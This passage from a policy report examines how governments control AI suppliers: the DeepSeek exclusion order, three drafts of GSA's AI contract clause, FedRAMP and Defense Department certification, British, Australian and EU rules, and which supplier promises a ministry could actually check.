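It is harder to justify the same treatment for every product with DeepSeek anywhere in its history. Most of the risks that DHS lists depend on text reaching DeepSeek, which normally wouldn't happen in four of the six rows of the table above. The risk of a hidden trigger in the weights is a fair argument for the ban, but it would apply to any Chinese developer's model, and the order names only DeepSeek and its affiliates. An agency could comply by switching to a model from MiniMax, which later admitted storing links from prompts marked for zero retention.

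Other American measures target different companies. Z.ai, for example, is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts its access to American technology but doesn't stop agencies from using its models. Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that a government panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to that list, but by June 2026 the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. So a company's absence from one list doesn't mean officials have examined its products and found them safe.

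A ban on every Chinese model would not have stopped most of the leaks described in earlier sections, such as the theft of customers' tokens from the American firm Salesloft. Banning suppliers by country of origin would be even more awkward for European governments. If they barred every supplier that a foreign state could compel, they would have to remove Microsoft as well as DeepSeek, and few of them could do their daily work without Microsoft.

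Bans can also stop safe and useful work. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, a civilian agency, so on a plain reading it now needs an exception to keep testing DeepSeek's models on its own servers. CISA would probably grant one. A small agency that wants to sort old records with a DeepSeek model on an isolated machine would find it harder to show a compelling justification, even though the records could not reach China from that machine.

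The Czech approach would allow that use, but somebody then has to verify that the model is isolated, which an agency with skilled staff can do. A complete ban may be safer for an agency without such staff, provided its suppliers tell it truthfully which models they use.

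## Contract terms and security certification

An agency can't remove a banned model that it doesn't know about, and the easiest way to find one may be a contract that requires the supplier to name it. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchasing contracts for much of the federal government, proposed such a requirement in 2026. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the first draft of its AI clause, gave contractors 30 days after winning a contract to disclose every AI system they used for the work. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) describes a disclosure duty in the second draft too. Unlike an exclusion order, the clause also limits what suppliers may do with the data they receive.

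### Three versions of the American clause

GSA published the first draft on 6 March 2026, the second on 17 June and the final text at the end of September. The clause took effect on 19 October. GSA issued it as a class deviation, a way of using new contract terms before the formal rulemaking that would make them permanent. Contracting officers may add it to existing contracts but do not have to. GSA intended the clause for its government-wide contracts, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, so an agency that buys directly from a supplier may never use it.

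| Question | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which AI does it cover? | Any AI system | Language models that process government data, except those embedded in common commercial products or incidental to the purchase | Language models that are a material feature of the product |
| What about AI the contractor uses itself? | Covered if used for the contract | Covered if used for the contract | Outside the clause unless the government receives or uses the tool, or the contracting officer lists it |
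| May the AI be foreign? | No | Yes, but with a preference for American AI and checks on foreign control | Requirements on ownership and foreign control remain, with relief for some open models |
| Which other companies must comply? | Anyone who provides, operates or licenses the AI | Developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Subcontractors that handle government data |
| When may the government suspend use? | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | At any time |

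The March draft of GSA's AI contract clause went furthest, banning any AI component that a non-American entity had made, developed or controlled. This would have ruled out French models as well as Chinese ones. The draft also gave the government a licence to use the AI for "any lawful Government purpose", the same phrase that was behind the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that GSA had pulled back from both terms by June.

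### Who may use and read the data

Under the March draft, the government owned everything its staff sent to the AI system, everything the system produced, and any model the supplier customised for it. The supplier could use this material only to perform the contract, not to train or improve a model or guide its own sales. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the fullest press account of the final text, lists many changes but none to ownership or the training ban, so both presumably stand.

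GSA changed what the government owns. The law firm Wiley's alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, notes that a supplier's "background data" now includes reference material and knowledge bases it developed independently of the contract. The clause also overrides conflicting terms of service, even if an official accepts them by clicking a button. A supplier therefore can't rely on its standard terms to keep prompts for longer than the contract allows.

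The most useful new definition for preventing leaks is "government usage context". It covers records that exist because officials used the model and that, alone or together, reveal how the government works or support an inference about its nonpublic activities. Telemetry showing that four people in an appeals unit worked until midnight before a court ruling would probably qualify, even though it contains no text from a case file. The definition resembles a test that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, proposed at a GSA listening session in July.

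The final clause is looser than the March draft about staff access. The draft called for "eyes off" handling, in which the supplier's employees could read government data only when strictly necessary to run the system or respond to an incident. The supplier had to log and justify each case and let the government see the log. The final text allows access by companies that provide hosting, technical support, security, maintenance and similar services, "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. This list of who needs access is realistic, but a support company will usually decide for itself what is necessary.

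Some record of this access may still reach the buyer. According to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), the supplier of a system that acts as an agent must provide a summary of intermediate actions, the sources retrieved, the models that handled the request and any access by human reviewers. The duty covers only what the system performs and records, so the summary will not include an engineer's access if the supplier's software does not log it.

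*GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) describes terms in the June draft about suppliers that a foreign adversary controls or could compel. The final clause still has requirements on origin, ownership, jurisdiction and foreign control. Terms like these can exclude a supplier or make it disclose its owners, but they can't release it from a legal order.

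### Passing the terms down the chain

The casework supplier may sign the contract, but the AI developer and the hosting company also receive the text. A flow-down clause is a term that the main contractor must pass on to its own suppliers. GSA's final version applies to subcontractors that work on the design, deployment or operation of a model processing government data. It defines a subcontractor as a company that "processes, transmits, or handles" such data. That definition appears to cover a router that only forwards prompts.

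The contractor's evidence of compliance is all paperwork: signed flow-down terms, written statements from subcontractors and records of its own checks. The three hosts that forwarded MiniMax requests to the developer could have signed the same statements, perhaps in good faith.

GSA does not require the contractor to pass on the requirements about foreign control for open-source software components or for fully open models, whose developers publish the weights, code and training data. This exemption does not cover models with public weights but no public training data, such as DeepSeek's. But a developer that only publishes weights never handles the government's data, so it does not seem to be a subcontractor. The contractor presumably has to check the origin of such a model itself.

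This arrangement makes some sense for hidden triggers, because outsiders can at least search published training data for them. It has little to do with where prompts go, because downloaded weights don't send data anywhere. An open-source library can still send prompts to outsiders if it receives a poisoned update.

### Notices, incidents and deletion

GSA requires the contractor to tell the government within seven days of identifying a change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes the answers worse. Zava points out that the seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, so the buyer gets no advance warning. All these triggers concern the model's behaviour, which leaves a bigger gap for data protection. The duty would not apply if the supplier began sending prompts to another company and the answers stayed just as good.

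The March draft required contractors to give 30 days' notice before adding a new service provider, and to state the provider's name and what it would do. That would have given agencies a month to react to a change like Microsoft's addition of Anthropic to Copilot. Neither Zava nor Will reports this requirement in the final clause, so a buyer that copies the clause should make sure its own contract includes it.

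When a supplier replaces a model, it must make reasonable efforts to let the government use the old and new models side by side for at least 30 days, or 15 days for a minor version. The ministry could use that time to capture traffic again and ask who hosts the new model. But if another company controls the retirement date, the contractor only has to pass on that company's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the new model as soon as it can. Zava gives the example of Anthropic, which told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire one of its models on 30 November. An agency that heard five business days later would have had about 54 days left.

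Incident reporting also changed. The March draft required suppliers to report a confirmed or suspected security incident within 72 hours of discovering it, provide daily updates until it was over, and keep logs for at least 90 days. According to Wiley's alert, the final text requires them to notify the contracting officer within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause. A break-in at a supplier that had complied with the clause might not be a violation, although other federal reporting rules could still apply. Suppliers also can't report incidents they haven't noticed, such as the thefts that Dragos found.

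The deletion terms are the strongest part of the final clause. When the contract ends, the supplier must permanently delete government data and anything it customised for the government, and document the deletion. This includes "fine-tuned model weights, embeddings, indexes, and caches", as well as copies and backups. Many contracts mention only files, which would let a supplier keep the embeddings and the fine-tuned model. The duty applies only when the contract ends, so the ministry would still need a separate limit on how long the supplier may keep prompts before then.

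### Features that arrive inside other products

The June draft exempted models embedded in common commercial products, such as word processors, and models incidental to a purchase, according to Parker Poe's *General Services Administration Proposes New AI Data Safeguarding Requirements for Government Contractors* (2026). The exemption was similar to the one in the White House's buying rules. It would have exempted many of the features that officials use most, including the assistant inside Word, from the draft's requirements.

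The final text drops that exemption. It expressly covers document and productivity tools with a language model if the model is a "material feature" and government data goes into or comes out of it. The clause is automatically deleted from a contract if the government doesn't need or use the product's model and no government data passes through it.

This is a clear improvement because the test now depends on what the model does with the data rather than on how common the product is. But the meaning of "material" is open to dispute. The ministry rents its casework product mainly to keep records, so the supplier could call a summary button a minor extra. The ministry would have a good reply once hundreds of caseworkers used the button every day, but by then the assistant would have been processing files for months. A grammar checker might never count as material.

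The clause covers only language models, so it would not apply to a face-recognition camera at a border crossing. It also generally excludes a contractor's internal tools. If a support engineer pastes an error log with an applicant's name into the supplier's own chatbot, the data goes to another AI system that this clause probably does not govern, and the ministry would have to rely on general confidentiality terms. No procurement clause covers a browser extension that an official installs for free.

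### Industry's objections and what GSA changed

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft, and the main dispute was about responsibility. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, which runs other companies' models on its platform, objected to answering for systems it does not control. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule, arguing among other things that the agency had no authority to issue one for the whole government. For Nvidia, which publishes open models, the problem was that the June draft could impose duties on a developer that had only published a model and would never see government data.

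The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, whose members make a significant share of the sales under GSA's contracts, argued in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that contractors generally could not "prevent commercial providers from conducting human content review". The trade group PSC (2026) called the flow-down duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models and asked for a phased start. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small technology firms, also objected to the flow-down duties and to wording that seemed to demand perfect security.

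GSA did not plan to publish a line-by-line list of its changes, so most of its answers have to be inferred by comparing the texts. It accepted Nvidia's argument and tied the duties to handling data. It partly agreed with Palantir. The main contractor remains responsible for carrying out the clause but only has to use "best efforts" when vetting its AI subcontractors. An agency spokesperson said the revisions reduced duplicate burdens and made the clause more commercially workable.

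The coalition's point about human review deserves more weight than the companies' general complaints about cost. The coalition in effect admits that a contractor may sell the government access to a model without being able to stop the model's provider from reading the prompts. If so, a looser promise makes the contract easier to sign but doesn't protect the data. An agency with sensitive files would do better to choose a provider that has switched off human review, or to run the model on systems the provider can't access.

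Reactions to the final text of the GSA clause on AI acquisitions were more positive. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, called it a stronger foundation for protecting government data (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). The Alliance for Digital Innovation, which represents technology companies, still thought several terms could keep firms out of the market.

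### What American certification tests

A contract records what the supplier promises, and an outsider checks some of those promises during certification. GSA runs the main American certification scheme for civilian agencies, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP).

The cloud company's service falls into one of three levels, low, moderate or high, according to the harm that a breach could do. Each level has a list of security controls from a federal catalogue, with more than 300 at the moderate level. They cover, for example, who can log in, how the service encrypts data and how quickly the company repairs flaws. In the traditional process, an accredited assessor reads the documents, interviews staff, examines samples of the settings and runs a penetration test. An agency then decides whether to authorise the service. Other agencies can reuse the results, and the company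 must keep reporting on its security.

The assessor examines only the parts of a product that fall inside its authorisation boundary. Suppose the ministry's casework product had passed at the moderate level in 2024, two years before the supplier added the assistant. The certificate would describe a product that sent no prompts to an AI developer. FedRAMP has procedures for significant changes, but a buyer who sees the product's name on a list of authorised services still has to ask whether the assistant and its model endpoint are inside the boundary.

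In 2025 the programme began a faster process called FedRAMP 20x, which replaces much of the written description with evidence that can be collected and checked automatically. That August it gave priority to chatbots and similar AI services for routine use by federal workers. To qualify, suppliers had to offer features that large organisations need, such as central control of logins, and guarantee that they would keep customers' data separate. This priority mainly shortened the wait for authorisation. The authorisation is evidence about the cloud service around the model, not about what the model has memorised or whether a planted instruction can change its behaviour.

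The Defense Department adds its own requirements, which it groups into impact levels.

| Level | Data | Main addition |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public and less sensitive unclassified information | Largely relies on FedRAMP |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information, such as personnel or export-controlled files | More controls and protected network connections |
| 5 | More sensitive unclassified information and unclassified national security systems | Separation from customers outside the federal government |
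| 6 | Information up to SECRET | Separate classified infrastructure and cleared staff |

These levels restrict where the data is and who may handle it, so they cover remote support better than most commercial certificates do. But a supplier can meet the wording of such a rule without meeting its purpose, as Microsoft did with its digital escorts. An assessor who checked only the list of account holders would not have found the engineers in China.

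In section 1512 of the defence policy act for fiscal year 2026, Congress also called for a department-wide policy on AI security within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. The section lists threats such as data leakage, planted instructions and model files that carry harmful code. Section 1513 called for a framework of physical and cyber security requirements for companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department, and a way to add those requirements to its procurement rules. It also required a progress report to Congress by the same date.

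Both deadlines had passed by the end of 2026, but they applied to the department, not its suppliers. Suppliers have to meet new requirements only when the department puts them in its procurement rules or a contract. A buyer therefore could not assume from the act that any AI product had passed a new test. The act separately bans DeepSeek, in section 1532, but this does not certify the products it still allows.

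### What an audit takes on the supplier's word

An assessor can examine how the supplier encrypts prompts in transit, who may access stored prompts and how the supplier separates customers' search indexes. Penetration testers can try to open another customer's files. The assessor can also check whether logs exist and compare a sample with the access policy. These checks provide good evidence about the inside of the supplier's system, which the ministry cannot inspect itself.

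The list of companies that receive data is harder to audit, because the assessor usually starts from the supplier's own diagram. A test may reveal a forgotten connection to a logging company, but it will not reveal that a host privately forwards requests elsewhere if the host is outside the assessment boundary. Telemetry from a caseworker's phone or browser also often goes unexamined, because the assessment covers the cloud service and not the device.

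Assessors must rely almost entirely on the supplier's statements for some questions. An assessor can read the setting that deletes prompts after seven days and may check that old records have disappeared from one database, but cannot prove that no engineer made another copy. Nor can the assessor prove that the supplier keeps a promise not to train on prompts. The assessor can establish which countries have power over the supplier, but not whether any of them has issued a secret order. Certification that covers only the cloud service does not test whether a telecoms company can infer topics from the size of packets after they leave the service.

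### Britain, Australia and the European Union

Britain relies more on guidance and powers over suppliers than on a single contract clause for AI. Its AI Playbook tells departments to involve their commercial and security specialists early. A separate procurement notice lists questions that departments can ask bidders about their use of AI. Neither document binds a supplier until a department writes the supplier's answers into a contract.

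The Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, gives the government stronger powers. Ministers can investigate a supplier that may threaten national security and put it on a debarment list. An individual department can also exclude such a supplier from a competition, but generally needs a minister's agreement. Public contracts contain an implied right to end the agreement if the supplier becomes excludable after winning, and this right can extend to problems with subcontractors. These powers help once officials know about a dangerous owner or partner, but they don't help officials discover where prompts go.

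The British government published a code of practice for the cyber security of AI in January 2025. One of its 13 principles calls for the organisation operating an AI system to explain to users where and how it will use, access and store their data, including whether employees will review it. The code is voluntary, and a supplier can declare its support without passing a test. Suppliers in the government's cloud catalogue also write much of their own security descriptions, so buyers have to look for independent evidence.

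Australia has a more formal system for cloud services. Assessors endorsed by the Australian Signals Directorate compare a service with the government's security manual, often up to the PROTECTED level. Each agency reads the assessors' report, which does not give a pass or fail, and decides whether to accept the remaining risks. This is slower than checking for a certificate, but it makes the weaknesses harder for officials to ignore. A separate certification scheme for hosting companies covers who owns and controls them.

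Australia's Digital Transformation Agency also publishes model AI clauses that agencies can copy. They cover both the purchase of AI systems and a seller's use of AI in its own work, and they limit the use of the agency's data for training. The clauses on a seller's own work fill the gap that GSA left when it exempted contractors' internal tools. But the clauses are optional, and an agency that renews an old software contract without adding them gets no protection from them.

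The European Commission published its Cloud Sovereignty Framework in October 2025 for a cloud purchase of up to €180 million. The framework scores bidders on eight objectives and defines five levels of assurance, from no sovereignty to full European control. The objective covering exposure to foreign laws such as the CLOUD Act carries 10% of the total score, compared with 20% for the supply chain, so on the score alone a bidder could do badly on jurisdiction and still win. To prevent this, the buyer can set a minimum level for each objective.

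France's SecNumCloud certificate is stricter. It limits owners from outside the EU to 24% of a provider's shares individually and 39% together, and requires protection against foreign legal orders. This kind of certificate covers legal compulsion, which FedRAMP does not need to cover for American companies serving American agencies. It also excludes many services that European ministries already use.

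EU governments have argued for years about whether a common European cloud certificate should include a similar requirement. In January 2026 the Commission proposed a revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act that would allow restrictions on high-risk suppliers in critical sectors. The European Parliament and the member states must still agree to the revision. The Commission's Cloud and AI Development Act, if adopted, could affect public purchases more directly. Until such rules apply, the framework's scores bind only bidders in purchases that use it.

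### Which promises the ministry could check

The ministry could copy GSA's clause into its next contract with the casework supplier and also require the supplier to announce new recipients of the ministry's data. It has much less bargaining power than the American government, so it should know which promises are worth pressing for.

| Promise | How the ministry could check it | What the check would miss |
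|---|---|---|
| Access to a replacement model before the switch | Connect to it and run the ministry's own tests | Changes after the tests |
| A record of sources, models and human access | Request one during the trial | Anything the system does not record |
| The same terms for subcontractors | Ask for the signed terms | Companies the supplier left out, and broken promises |
| Notice of new companies receiving data | Compare notices with subprocessor lists and network traffic | Forwarding between outside servers |
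| No unnecessary reading by staff | Compare access logs with support requests | Copies made outside the logged system |
| No training on case files | Plant invented details and question later models | Most training on the files |
| Deletion at the end | Inspect the deletion record and try the old accounts | Hidden copies and forgotten backups |
| No disclosure under a foreign order | None | Any secret order |

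The ministry can verify the first two promises before it depends on them. Zava recommends using a trial to connect to the replacement model, request an activity record and see what is missing. He would also ask for the format of the deletion record before signing. If it lists only uploaded files, the ministry can have the supplier add embeddings, logs and backups while the supplier still wants the contract.

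The test for whether the developer trained on the letters is much weaker. If the ministry had planted an invented phone number in its letters and the developer's next model reproduced it, that would be strong evidence of a breach. But the developer might have trained on the letters even if the model did not reproduce the number.

For the promises at the bottom of the table, the ministry mostly relies on remedies after a breach. It could suspend the assistant, end the contract or claim compensation, but it would first need to learn of the breach and prove who caused it. If the contract is terminated for the contractor's fault, GSA's clause also caps the contractor's share of decommissioning costs at 25% of the value of the affected order. On a $400,000 order, that is $100,000, which might not pay for moving 2,000 people to another product. The cap does not apply to the harm to an asylum applicant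 whose file has reached the government she fled, but no payment would get the file back.
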